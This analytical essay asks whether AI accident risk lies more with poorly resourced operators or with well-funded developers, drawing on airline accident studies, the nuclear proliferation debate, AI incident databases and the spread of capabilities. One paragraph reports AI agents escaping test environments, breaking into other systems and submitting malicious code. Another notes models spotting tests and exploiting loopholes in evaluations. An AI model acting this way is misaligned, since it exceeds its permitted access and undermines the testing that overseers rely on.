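Airlines are a good place to look for a link between an operator's resources and its safety, because public records cover both flights and crashes, which makes it possible to calculate each airline's accident rate. Nobody has such figures for AI. A second comparison, nuclear weapons, has much less data, but scholars have argued for decades about whether new and poorer nuclear states will have more accidents.

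### Low profits and accidents at American airlines

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. They had about 980 accidents, meaning events that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged the aircraft. Rose measured each airline's financial health by its operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax, and fitted this model:

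expected accidents in a year = flights × e^(*a* + *b* × last year's margin + other factors).

The other factors included the average length of flights, the airline's experience, its share of international flights and the year. Using the previous year's margin matters because an accident can itself reduce profits.

A one-standard-deviation increase in the margin (7.6 percentage points) was associated with about 7 per cent fewer accidents, or a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million flights at the rates of the early 1980s. The estimate is 1.8 times its standard error, a little short of the usual threshold for significance. Rose got a larger and more precise estimate by comparing each airline with its own long-run average. The association is therefore unlikely to arise just because some managers are good at both profits and safety while others are bad at both.

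The link seemed strongest at the 15 smallest airlines, which made fewer than 75,000 flights a year. At these airlines, a margin 7.6 points lower was associated with roughly a fifth more accidents, while the six largest airlines showed no clear effect. This difference between small and large airlines could be due to chance, but chance does not easily explain the difference in reported incidents, which are hazards that stop short of an accident. At small airlines, each extra point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 per cent fewer incidents. Incident data are less reliable because airlines report some incidents themselves, but if struggling airlines hid more of theirs, the true effect would be stronger.

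Rose suggested several reasons why safety at small airlines might depend more on profits. Small airlines may find it harder to borrow in a bad year. They also make too few flights for their accident record to reveal much about their safety, so customers and insurers may be slower to punish them for skimping on it. And the regulator may watch the largest airlines more closely. Rose could not tell from the data which explanation was right.

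But Rose did not find that small airlines had more accidents per flight. At break-even, the model's estimated accident rate is about 6 per cent higher for small airlines than for medium-sized ones, and about 12 per cent higher for the largest airlines, but neither difference is statistically significant. The difference by region was much larger, with Alaskan carriers having about three and a half times as many accidents per flight as comparable carriers elsewhere. Rose also left out commuter airlines, so even the small airlines in the study were among the larger firms in the industry.

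Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, again found that lower profits went with more accidents, using more years of data from after deregulation in 1978. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found a different pattern in 133 American airlines that had 915 accidents between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*, accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target. The chance of an accident was 7 per cent lower for every 10 per cent by which the airline missed or beat its target. Madsen found the same pattern when he repeated the analysis with 5,829 incidents.

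Madsen drew on the behavioural theory of the firm, in which managers judge results against a goal and change their behaviour when they are near it (The Daily Universe, *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk*, 2012). He doubted that anyone consciously cuts safety to reach a target, but thought people unknowingly take risks to reach one. His result resembles Stafford and colleagues' model of a race, in which the laggard gambles only if it has some chance of winning.

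Rose assumed that accidents rise or fall steadily with profits, so the model could not have detected a peak in the middle. Rose also measured profits themselves, whereas Madsen compared them with managers' targets. An airline that makes 1 per cent every year is poor, but it is on target if its managers expect 1 per cent. Madsen's finding is therefore compatible with persistently poor airlines being less safe, and conflicts with Rose's only over what happens when an airline has an unusually bad year. Both studies support the idea that financial pressure affects safety, but neither compares operators that can afford proper maintenance with operators that can't.

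### Airlines in richer and poorer regions

A comparison across countries covers a much wider range of resources. The International Air Transport Association, or IATA, a trade body with more than 370 member airlines, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. That is 1.32 per million flights worldwide, compared with 7.86 for African carriers. (IATA groups North Africa with the Middle East.)

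| Accidents per million flights | World, 2025 | African carriers, 2025 | World, 2021–25 | African carriers, 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jets | 1.03 | 3.59 | 0.98 | 5.37 |
| Turboprops | 4.08 | 14.96 | 3.70 | 14.40 |
| All aircraft | 1.32 | 7.86 | 1.27 | 9.37 |

African carriers had seven accidents in 2025, which by the usual statistical standard is compatible with an underlying rate of about 3 to 16 per million flights. Even 3 is more than twice the world rate, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Chance could easily explain the apparent improvement from 2024, when 11 accidents produced a rate of 12.13. Rates based on so few accidents can change sharply from year to year. Among carriers in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, four accidents raised the turboprop rate from zero in 2024 to 64.86 in 2025.

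Aircraft type explains a little of the gap. Turboprops, which are propeller aircraft with turbine engines, have about four times as many accidents per flight as jets, and five of the seven African accidents involved them. IATA's figures imply that turboprops made about 37 per cent of African carriers' flights, compared with under 10 per cent worldwide. If African carriers had matched the world rate for each type, their overall rate would have been

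0.63 × 1.03 + 0.37 × 4.08 ≈ 2.2 per million.

That is well above 1.32 but far below 7.86. Within each type, the five-year average for African carriers is also about four to five times the world average.

This still doesn't isolate the effect of the airlines' own resources, because a carrier in a poor country also depends on that country's airports, air traffic control and regulator. IATA found that airport facilities contributed to 16 per cent of accidents worldwide, and that rigid obstacles near runways had probably made some survivable accidents fatal. An airline cannot fix these problems by spending more on pilots. Richer regions also don't always have lower accident rates. Over the five years, carriers in North America had 1.33 accidents per million flights and those in Asia-Pacific had 0.99.

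### Members, audits and deaths

IATA's member airlines had 0.72 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 3.09 for other airlines. Together with the world total, these rates imply that non-members made about a quarter of all flights and had 30 of the 51 accidents. But members have to pass IATA's operational safety audit, a regular check of an airline's management and procedures, so a badly run airline may never join. Some of the gap would probably remain even if IATA did nothing for its members' safety.

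The audit's record has the same problem. Audited airlines had 0.98 accidents per million flights, and unaudited ones had 2.55. The audit also covers some airlines outside IATA. If all IATA members are on the audit register, subtracting their figures from the audited total leaves the non-members with about nine accidents in 1.5 million flights, or roughly 6 per million, which is worse than the unaudited airlines. Nine accidents in one year are weak evidence, and these airlines may fly unusually difficult routes. But the result is still a reason not to credit the audit with the whole difference between 0.98 and 2.55 when considering a similar audit for AI.

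Two crashes, Air India flight 171 and PSA Airlines flight 5342, a regional flight in the United States, accounted for 305 of the 394 deaths on board in 2025, or 77 per cent. A crash in the Commonwealth of Independent States killed another 48 people, which leaves 41 deaths for all other accidents. African carriers therefore had 14 per cent of the accidents but at most about 10 per cent of the deaths.

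A passenger on an African carrier was nevertheless in much more danger. IATA's fatality risk, which measures the share of people on board who die regardless of the aircraft's size, was 2.19 per million flights for African carriers and 0.17 worldwide. Both figures depend heavily on a few crashes, and the African figure had been zero the year before. Still, one group of operators can have the highest accident rate while most deaths occur elsewhere because of a single large jet crash.

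### Would new nuclear states have more accidents?

*The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, first published as a book in 1995, is a debate between Sagan and Waltz about whether weaker states could handle a technology in which one accident might be catastrophic. Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist, thought they could. He argued that new nuclear states "have every incentive" to look after their weapons because an accidental launch would invite retaliation, and that the older nuclear powers had all kept control through a period of crude weapons and bitter rivalry. He also thought that a state without expert scientists and engineers could not build the weapons.

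Scott Sagan replied that a state's interest in safety doesn't ensure that its armed forces act on it. Large organisations follow routines, and their units pursue their own goals, such as a bigger budget or a promotion. Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which predicts that serious accidents will eventually happen in any system whose parts interact in ways nobody fully understands and where events follow one another too fast for anyone to step in. Adding backup devices can make matters worse by making the system harder to understand. Organisations also struggle to learn from mistakes, because leaders find it easier to dismiss an operator than to change a bad procedure, and operators who know this hide their errors.

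Sagan gave five reasons why new nuclear states would face greater risks than the old ones:

- Some lack the money and organisation to build good safety devices. United Nations inspectors who saw Iraq's bomb design after the 1991 Gulf War thought a rifle bullet might set it off.
- Most developed their weapons in secret, which limits outside scrutiny and prevents full tests. South African engineers judged that their own first device fell short of safety standards.
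- Rivals such as India and Pakistan share a border, so they have very little time to check a warning.
- Leaders who fear being killed in a first strike may let lower commanders decide when to fire, as Saddam Hussein did with chemical and biological weapons in 1990–91.
- Political unrest can lead to fighting near weapons, sabotage or rushed tests.

Only the first reason is mainly about resources, though Sagan added that poorer states would also have less reliable warning systems. The others concern secrecy, geography, fear and politics, which a larger budget would not necessarily change.

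Sagan's best-documented examples come from the United States. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the air force put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California, then launched the tenth over the Pacific in a previously scheduled test. Nobody responsible had considered that the Soviet Union might mistake the launch for an attack. At a base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so they could launch them without authorisation, and someone later altered the evidence to hide this from higher command. Air defence headquarters also received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, because a radar operator had loaded a test tape that simulated an attack.

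A backup for the American warning radar at Thule, Greenland, created a new danger. Commanders kept a bomber carrying thermonuclear weapons circling above the radar so they could tell whether a loss of contact meant a broken link or a Soviet attack. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission crashed near the base. There was no nuclear explosion, but one would have looked like confirmation of an attack.

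Sagan chose the United States as a hard test, reasoning that if professional forces under civilian control made such errors, weaker states would make more. That is plausible, but the United States had a huge arsenal on high alert, and several of the errors arose from the arsenal's size and complexity. A poor state with ten warheads in a locked store has fewer ways to have an accident. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, cites Jordan Seng's argument that minor nuclear states have advantages in controlling their weapons. Sagan partly agreed, and urged the United States and Russia to become more like some new nuclear states, with small arsenals and warheads stored apart from missiles.

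### India and Pakistan since 1998

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Just before Pakistan's tests, its intelligence officers wrongly told the prime minister that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to attack the test site. Sagan (2004), in *Nuclear Dangers in South Asia*, cites this false warning as evidence for the pessimists, along with a 2001 accident at an Indian factory, where a missile went off during an inspection, flew through an official's body and injured five other people. The missile was a Milan, a conventional anti-tank weapon, so the accident shows carelessness with explosives rather than with nuclear weapons.

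The most serious accident came on 9 March 2022, when India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that landed about 125 kilometres inside Pakistan. DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022) says the missile damaged a wall but no casualties were reported. TRT World describes the BrahMos as nuclear-capable. India first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance, but after an inquiry it dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures. The Quint's *BrahMos ‘Misfire’* asks how the two explanations fit together. Sagan's theory predicts that leaders will blame operators, but the officers may really have been at fault, and India has not published enough for outsiders to judge.

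Neither country is known to have had an accidental nuclear explosion in the 28 years since the tests. Waltz's supporters can count that as a success, but 28 years is a short record for such a rare event. It rules out only a combined annual chance above about 10 per cent, by the calculation used earlier for tests without a failure. If the combined chance were 1 per cent a year, the two countries would have had a 75 per cent chance of avoiding an accident over that period. Narang and Sagan (2022), in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, attribute the absence of escalation in recent crises largely to luck. They also warn that newer nuclear states have fewer resources and less mature organisations.

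Arms Control Wonk (2009) called the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once while Waltz has to be right every time. This asymmetry is a good reason for caution about the spread of nuclear weapons, but it also makes Sagan's prediction hard to refute. Knopf also doubts that the record can settle the debate unless there are several nuclear wars, and adds that a theory that is usually right can still be a bad guide to policy if its few failures are disastrous.

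### What carries over to AI

Rose's explanations for the small airlines apply fairly well to AI. A small clinic has too few cases for its accident record to reveal a bad system, and it has little money to fall back on in a poor year. Madsen considered airlines a conservative test because they are so safe and heavily regulated. Madsen expected the same pattern in mining, shipping and nuclear power but did not study those industries.

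The size of the gap in accident rates between rich and poor airlines is a poor guide to AI, because every airline benefits from protections that AI operators may lack. A poor airline can buy the same type of aircraft as a rich one, and a regulator has normally certified that type before the manufacturer exports it. An AI operator can copy an open-weight model that nobody has certified for any use. If African carriers have six times the world's accident rate despite certification, the gap between AI operators might be wider. It might also be narrower, since a model doesn't wear out or need spare parts. Certification would help less with AI than with aircraft, because a model that works in one hospital can fail in the next. Aircraft obey the same physics everywhere, although Alaska's accident rate shows that local conditions still matter.

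Airlines also learn from one another's crashes. Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, the state where an accident happens must investigate it. IATA found that states had completed only 63 per cent of the reports due on accidents from 2019 to 2023. The figure was 78 per cent in North America and 19 per cent in Africa, so airlines learn least from each accident in the region with the highest accident rate. Poverty does not fully explain the gap, because the Commonwealth of Independent States had the highest completion rate, at 81 per cent. No comparable treaty requires anyone to investigate AI failures, and some, such as ranking an emergency call wrongly, can go unnoticed.

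Waltz's point about engineers does not carry over to AI. A state that can build a nuclear weapon must have skilled people, some of whom can also look after the weapon, but an operator that downloads a model needs hardly any of the skill that went into making it.

Sagan's argument applies in part to small operators of AI. The theory of normal accidents fits a large organisation that connects many automated systems better than a clinic that uses one model to read X-rays, because the clinic's system is fairly simple and leaves time to correct mistakes. But an organisation of any size can blame the last person who used the system. If the ambulance service dismisses a dispatcher for following a bad ranking, it will keep the same model, and the next dispatcher will have a good reason not to report the model's errors.

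## Does the greater danger lie with the least-resourced operators or the best-funded developers?

Errors that dispatchers keep to themselves are unlikely to reach any public record of AI accidents. The main records are collections of news stories, and the operators they list most often are companies such as Tesla, Meta and Google. At face value, this suggests that the greater danger lies with the best-funded developers, but the strength of that evidence depends partly on how cases get into the record.

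### From accident to database entry

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on volunteers to submit articles about AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm. An editor then decides whether each article describes a new incident or one already on file. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database. Just 123 named contributors had sent in 84 per cent of the submissions, and most of them submitted articles they happened to read instead of searching for cases.

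The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has automated the tracking of AI incidents and hazards. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (in which AI led to harm), hazards (in which it plausibly could) and irrelevant stories. The OECD accepts that the monitor probably captures only a subset of actual incidents and hazards.

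Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents in the OECD's monitor, six times as many as in the AIID. The difference in actual accidents may not be that large, because the monitor may list an article as a separate entry if it appears more than four days after the event, and some entries describe general trends.

The number of entries is also a poor measure of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged American users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but they estimated that the twelve covered between 10,000 and 110,000 conversations, because a few described whole patterns of use.

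A flaw that many operators share creates a similar difficulty. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, note that press reports often lack the technical details needed to tell one failure of a system from the next. The database therefore files near-identical failures as "variants" of a known incident, so if 200 small clinics had the same accident with the same model, it might show one incident.

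Most accidents never reach an editor. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, make a record that survives, and tell someone who will publish it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. The losses at each filter multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that an accident at a famous company has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of the first five filters, and one at a provincial ambulance service has a 40 per cent chance. About 33 per cent of the company's accidents would reach the database (0.8⁵), compared with 1 per cent of the service's (0.4⁵). The service would need 32 times as many accidents to look equally dangerous in the database.

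### Who the operators were

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Sixteen large technology companies, including OpenAI and Tesla, had developed or operated the system in 35 per cent of them. In almost 45 per cent of all incidents, one organisation had both developed and operated the system, and 68 per cent of those involved the large companies. That is about 31 per cent of all incidents, so nearly all the large companies' incidents came from products they ran themselves. They were rarely just the supplier, perhaps because borrowed models seldom cause harm, or because reporters seldom find out whose model a small operator was using.

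Government bodies, the other prominent group, were the users in 37 per cent of cases where one known organisation had built the system and another had used it. About a third of these government cases concerned the police. Some of these operators may well have lacked the money or staff to test what they bought, but Richards and colleagues did not classify operators by resources. They also warn that a small team of editors submitted many of the police cases.

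A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), combined the AIID, the OECD's monitor and a third collection called AIAAIC into 9,001 incidents. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76 per cent of the 1,901 incidents that could be matched to American securities filings. This seems to show even more concentration, but only companies that file with the American regulator could be in the matched sample. The five companies' matched incidents, about 1,445, make up 16 per cent of the full 9,001.

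Of the recorded incidents, 6,771 involved no company that files with the regulator. That group includes OpenAI, which had more incidents than any filing company except Alphabet. It must also include most of the small firms, clinics and foreign ministries in the record, along with anonymous criminals. Many entries involve misuse, such as deepfake scams, so even a complete breakdown by operator would not give each group's share of accidents.

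The geographical bias is easier to see. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that the United States accounted for 46.9 per cent of AIAAIC's cases in May 2024 and India for 2.3 per cent. India has about four times as many people, so the United States had roughly 85 times as many recorded cases per person. Americans may use AI more. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses it in some countries, and probably less than 10 per cent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But even if Americans were five times as likely to use AI, the United States would still have about 17 times as many recorded cases per user. Part of this gap may come from AIAAIC's method, which can assign a case to the country where it originated instead of the one where it did harm.

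Language probably explains much of the rest. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that all three collections rely mainly on English-language reporting. The AIID's most common sources were *The Guardian*, *The Verge* and *The New York Times*, and four named people had submitted about half of its incidents. A reporter in London is unlikely to hear that a credit-scoring system in a small town abroad has been wrongly rejecting applicants.

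Wealthy operators hide failures too. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the matched incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can collect full records of what their systems did but have little incentive to share their findings. But journalists, regulators and investors are watching Tesla anyway. The databases are therefore good evidence that large companies' own products often fail in public, but very weak evidence of how many accidents poor operators have.

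### Accidents at companies that could afford to prevent them

We learn more about causes from investigations of single accidents than from the databases. After Uber's fatal 2018 crash, the NTSB, the American transport accident investigator, had the car's own data. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing, and the software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist. It never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer avoid her, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Uber relied on the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on a phone.

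Besides switching off the emergency brake, Uber had removed a second employee from its test cars and rarely checked the recordings that would have shown drivers looking away. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but attributed the supervision failures behind it to the company's inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit lacked staff with a background in safety management, though it could surely have paid for a few, and for a second person in the car. An organisation can therefore have a large budget and very little assurance capacity.

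Cruise, the self-driving unit of General Motors, had its worst accident in October 2023 in San Francisco, when one of its robotaxis struck a woman whom another vehicle had already hit. According to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, the robotaxi failed to detect that she was underneath it and pulled to the side of the road, dragging her 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but here it made her injuries worse.

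Cruise's report to the federal regulator omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Claims Journal (2024) reports that the company admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, on top of a $1.5 million fine from the regulator. A law firm's review, quoted by Fortune (2024), criticised the former managers' "'us versus them' mentality with regulators." Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars because they all had the same fault. A careless company can therefore put a thousand copies of a faulty system on the road, compared with the single system at a careless clinic.

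More recent accidents involve much more capable systems. In July 2026, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test run by AISI, the British testing institute. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were off. AISI said no harm resulted. OpenAI and Anthropic have each disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other systems. These attacks were accidents, because nobody at the three organisations intended them. All three are among the organisations best equipped to prevent such accidents.

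None of these cases gives an accident rate. Uber and Cruise also drove far more automated miles than a poorly funded operator could have, and American investigators had the legal power to find out what went wrong. But the cases do show that money and expertise are not enough to prevent accidents.

### Why the first holders of a capability may matter most

A new capability exists first inside the company that trained the model. Its staff can use the model before any customer or outside evaluator has seen it, when nobody yet knows how it fails. Accidents that require a capability only the newest models have can happen only where those models are. A clinic running last year's model may misdiagnose patients, but that model won't break out of a test environment if it lacks the skill.

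Good testing reduces this danger less than one might hope. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The leading developers may therefore have the largest testing budgets and still know less about their newest model than a hospital knows about an X-ray program it has used for years. An undetected fault in a leading model also reaches every operator that uses it.

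If the best-funded developers pose the greater danger, a government with limited attention should focus on the few leading companies. It can inspect each one, and they have the staff to correct any problems it finds. This argument is convincing for accidents that depend on the newest capabilities, but its assumption that those capabilities will stay with a few companies for long is less convincing.

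### How long does the lead last?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the best measurement of the gap between open and closed models in one dangerous skill, hacking. On 70 short tasks of varying difficulty, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, including one with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The gap for open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months.

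The longer attacks are weaker evidence, because AISI tested them on only a few simulated networks, none with active defenders. The gap between open and closed models may also not stay this small. Two closed models released in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and its comparison does not show how quickly open models will match them. The result also covers only hacking. For AI in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the gap at four to eight months.

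A given skill also gets cheaper to use over time. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents. The difference between GLM-5.2, at $6.12, and Opus 4.6, at $15.17, was proportionally much smaller. The cheapest model did worse on the long attacks, so a small operator can't yet get everything a leading model can do at that price.

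Training costs fall as well, which lets more developers build strong models in the first place. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability takes computing worth *C* to train today, and nothing else changes, then

cost after *t* years = *C* ÷ 6ᵗ.

A capability that costs $100 million now would cost about $17 million in a year and $2.8 million in two. Turning the formula round gives the delay before a developer with a smaller budget *B* can afford it:

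delay in years = ln(*C* ÷ *B*) ÷ ln 6.

A developer with half the leader's computing budget would be under five months behind, and one with a tenth of it would be about fifteen months behind. A gap of four to seven months would fit a follower with roughly a third to a half of the leader's budget. Followers with less money may also keep up by training on answers from the leader's model or copying published methods, so the calculation can't be used to determine how much any of them spent. It also assumes that followers learn of each improvement as soon as the leader does.

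*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains that better efficiency lowers costs and gives more actors access to existing capabilities, but also lets the actors with the most computing power reach new ones. The leaders can therefore stay ahead indefinitely, while each capability they develop becomes available to others some months later. If so, the two sides of the debate are partly talking about different accidents. The leaders would have the first accident of each new kind, and the spread of the capability would determine how many more of that kind follow.

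### Using the delay to prepare

Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, calls this delay between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Toner argues that stopping the spread altogether is unrealistic when costs fall so fast, and that governments and companies should use the buffer to prepare defences. For hacking, that means finding and fixing vulnerable software before cheap models can exploit it. Pilz, Heim and Brown similarly see the leading developers' head start as a chance to discover dangers and warn others.

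The idea of a buffer, or time to prepare, fits misuse better than accidents. A bank can't control when criminals get a new model, so its time to prepare ends once the weights are public. An ambulance service can give itself more time by delaying its own use of the model. Waiting helps less if an operator has a rival or if its staff already use the model on their own phones.

Four to seven months is also short compared with the time local validation takes. The ambulance service's trial alongside its dispatchers would take about sixteen weeks and can't begin until the service has the model. The service could use the earlier months to save recordings and arrange access to hospital diagnoses, but only if it knew what was coming and had someone to do the work. For cyber defence, AISI describes the interval as a chance for defenders with access to the strongest closed models, a group that will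 leave out many of the poorest.

Early users can still discover general faults for later users. If leading hospitals find within six months that a model invents drug doses, and publish what they found, a clinic that adopts the model later can avoid the problem. But the hospitals may not publish it, as Cruise's false report suggests. Hospitals in London also won't discover how the model handles a rural dialect in another country, however long they use it.

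### The two groups with stronger models

The invented example of 5 well-resourced and 200 constrained operators shows what diffusion could do to the balance of harm. Originally, each constrained operator had a 4 per cent chance of an accident a year, and each accident did 10 units of harm. Suppose that stronger models now let these operators automate much more important work, so that an accident does 1,000 units of harm, as it does at the five. The group's expected harm rises from 80 to

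200 × 4% × 1,000 = 8,000 units a year,

compared with 50 for the five. All eight of its expected accidents a year would now exceed 500 units, the example's threshold for a catastrophe.

Stronger models may also fail less often. If the chance of an accident falls tenfold, to 0.4 per cent, the constrained group's expected harm falls to 800 units, which is still sixteen times that of the five well-resourced operators. Each constrained operator is now less likely to have an accident than a well-resourced one, but the group does more harm because it is forty times as large. The two totals would be equal only if the constrained operators' accident rate fell to 0.025 per cent, a fortieth of the rate at the five.

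These results depend heavily on who controls what, and on holding the five leading operators still while everyone else catches up.

| What changes | Constrained: chance, harm per accident | Expected harm | Well-resourced: chance, harm per accident | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4%, 10 | 80 | 1%, 1,000 | 50 |
| Constrained operators automate critical work | 4%, 1,000 | 8,000 | 1%, 1,000 | 50 |
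| Their models also become ten times as reliable | 0.4%, 1,000 | 800 | 1%, 1,000 | 50 |
| Only ten of the 200 automate critical work | 0.4%, 1,000 for ten and 10 for the rest | 48 | 1%, 1,000 | 50 |
| All 200 do, but accidents at the leaders become a hundred times worse | 0.4%, 1,000 | 800 | 1%, 100,000 | 5,000 |
| The leaders' systems become ten times as reliable too | 0.4%, 1,000 | 800 | 0.1%, 100,000 | 500 |

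A model's access to critical systems limits how much harm it can do. A clinic with 1,000 patients can't cause a national blackout, whatever model it runs, and most small operators probably resemble the clinic. But small states run power grids, ports and air defences, and small firms maintain software that much larger organisations depend on. If only ten of the 200 constrained operators run or maintain such systems, the two groups' expected harm is about equal. The number of critical systems that constrained operators control is therefore a better guide to the danger than the number of those operators.

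A tenfold gain in reliability is a generous assumption, because some accidents come from the operator's circumstances, such as a dark room, a failed connection or a dispatcher who has stopped reading the alarms. If these account for half of the original 4 per cent and a better model prevents none of them, a model ten times as reliable cuts the total only to 2.2 per cent, and expected harm is 4,400 units instead of 800. Operators may also check a better model less or give it harder work. However, a stronger model may work despite bad photographs and poor connections that would have made an older one fail.

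The best case for worrying about the leaders is in the last two rows of the table. The five get new models first, so if the 200 receive models a hundred times as consequential, the five's models would presumably have become more consequential too. If accidents at the five also become a hundred times worse, their expected harm rises to 5,000 units, more than six times that of the constrained group. If their systems then become ten times as reliable, the constrained group again has the higher expected harm, at 800 units to 500. Incident databases cannot supply these figures because hardly anyone has used the systems in question yet.

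As in the original example, a flaw in a shared model would leave expected harm unchanged but concentrate it in rare years. If the 0.4 per cent were the yearly chance that one flaw caused accidents at all 200 constrained operators, about one year in 250 would bring 200,000 units of harm. The chance of no such accident in ten years would be 96 per cent.

Even 200,000 may be too low, since the example adds up the harm at each operator separately. When one ambulance service's system fails, a neighboring province can usually take some of its calls. But if the same model has failed there too, patients in both provinces have to wait.

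## What can make up for missing testing capacity?

An operator that can't afford thousands of test cases can limit what it uses its system for, so that there is less to test and each mistake does less damage. It can also use tests that someone else has paid for. Most small operators will need to do both, because tests done elsewhere can't show whether the system works with their own equipment and patients.

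### What an operator can do itself

Narrowing the task takes almost no resources to set up. The ambulance service could let its model flag calls for a dispatcher to check again, but never let it lower a call's rank. A wrong flag would waste a minute instead of delaying an ambulance. A clinic can also narrow the group of patients whose scores it relies on. Carnimeo and colleagues cite research in which tuberculosis software did worse on people who had already had the disease, because the disease changes the shape and texture of the lungs. A cautious clinic would send all those people for a laboratory test, whatever their score. Narrowing stops working if staff gradually start using the system for other tasks, which is tempting when it seems to be doing well.

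In a silent trial, the system processes real cases as they arrive, but the staff treating the patients don't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a model that looks for blocked kidneys in infants' ultrasound scans. During development, the model ranked a blocked kidney above an unblocked one 90 per cent of the time. On 150 new patients it did so only 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, and it classed every kidney as blocked. The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The original scans were JPEGs, and many of the new ones were unprocessed PNGs. Saving the new scans as JPEGs raised the score to about 85 per cent.

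The trial needed only 150 patients to find that fault, which a central laboratory would probably have missed. The main expense is staff time to record the predictions and later find out what was wrong with each patient. Permission can be fairly easy to get. A British hospital approved a similar trial of X-ray software as a service evaluation because it changed nobody's care, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. But a silent trial can't show how staff will react once they see the output.

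Many systems also need a local cut-off score. A guide by the Stop TB Partnership, an international body that supports tuberculosis programmes, describes four ways to choose one for X-ray software:

- A full research study is the most rigorous.
- Iterative calibration starts with a rough cut-off. The programme tests a sample of people in the laboratory, adjusts the cut-off, and repeats this with a larger pool of results each time.
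- Reactive adjustment lowers the cut-off if too many people below it turn out to have tuberculosis, and raises it if too few of the laboratory tests are positive.
- "Set and forget" means keeping a published or manufacturer's cut-off for the whole programme. The guide doesn't generally recommend it.

The number of confirmed cases that a full study needs depends on the sensitivity *S* that the researchers expect and the margin of error *d* that they will accept:

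cases needed = 1.96² × *S*(1 − *S*) ÷ *d*².

For a sensitivity of 70 per cent and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 323. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of computer aided detection for tuberculosis in Ghana* describes a study with a target of 340 people with tuberculosis and 340 without, which took a year at 23 health facilities. If one patient in ten has tuberculosis, a single hospital would have to test about 3,400 patients to find 340 cases.

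### Abstaining and monitoring

A system can also abstain, which means passing a case to a person when its confidence is low. This requires no new test cases if the developer has already built it in, but it works badly on unfamiliar inputs, where the operator needs it most. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models that classify satellite images. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, average accuracy fell to 15 per cent, yet the models were still so confident that they would have abstained on almost no images. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) also found that abstention became less useful as inputs differed more from the training data. An operator could raise the confidence threshold, but *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* points out that choosing a threshold requires examples of both successes and failures from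 the place of use, and a small operator with a fairly good model will have very few failures.

People may also misread an abstention. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and asked how they would treat them. The experimental system was unrealistically good at abstaining because the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction.

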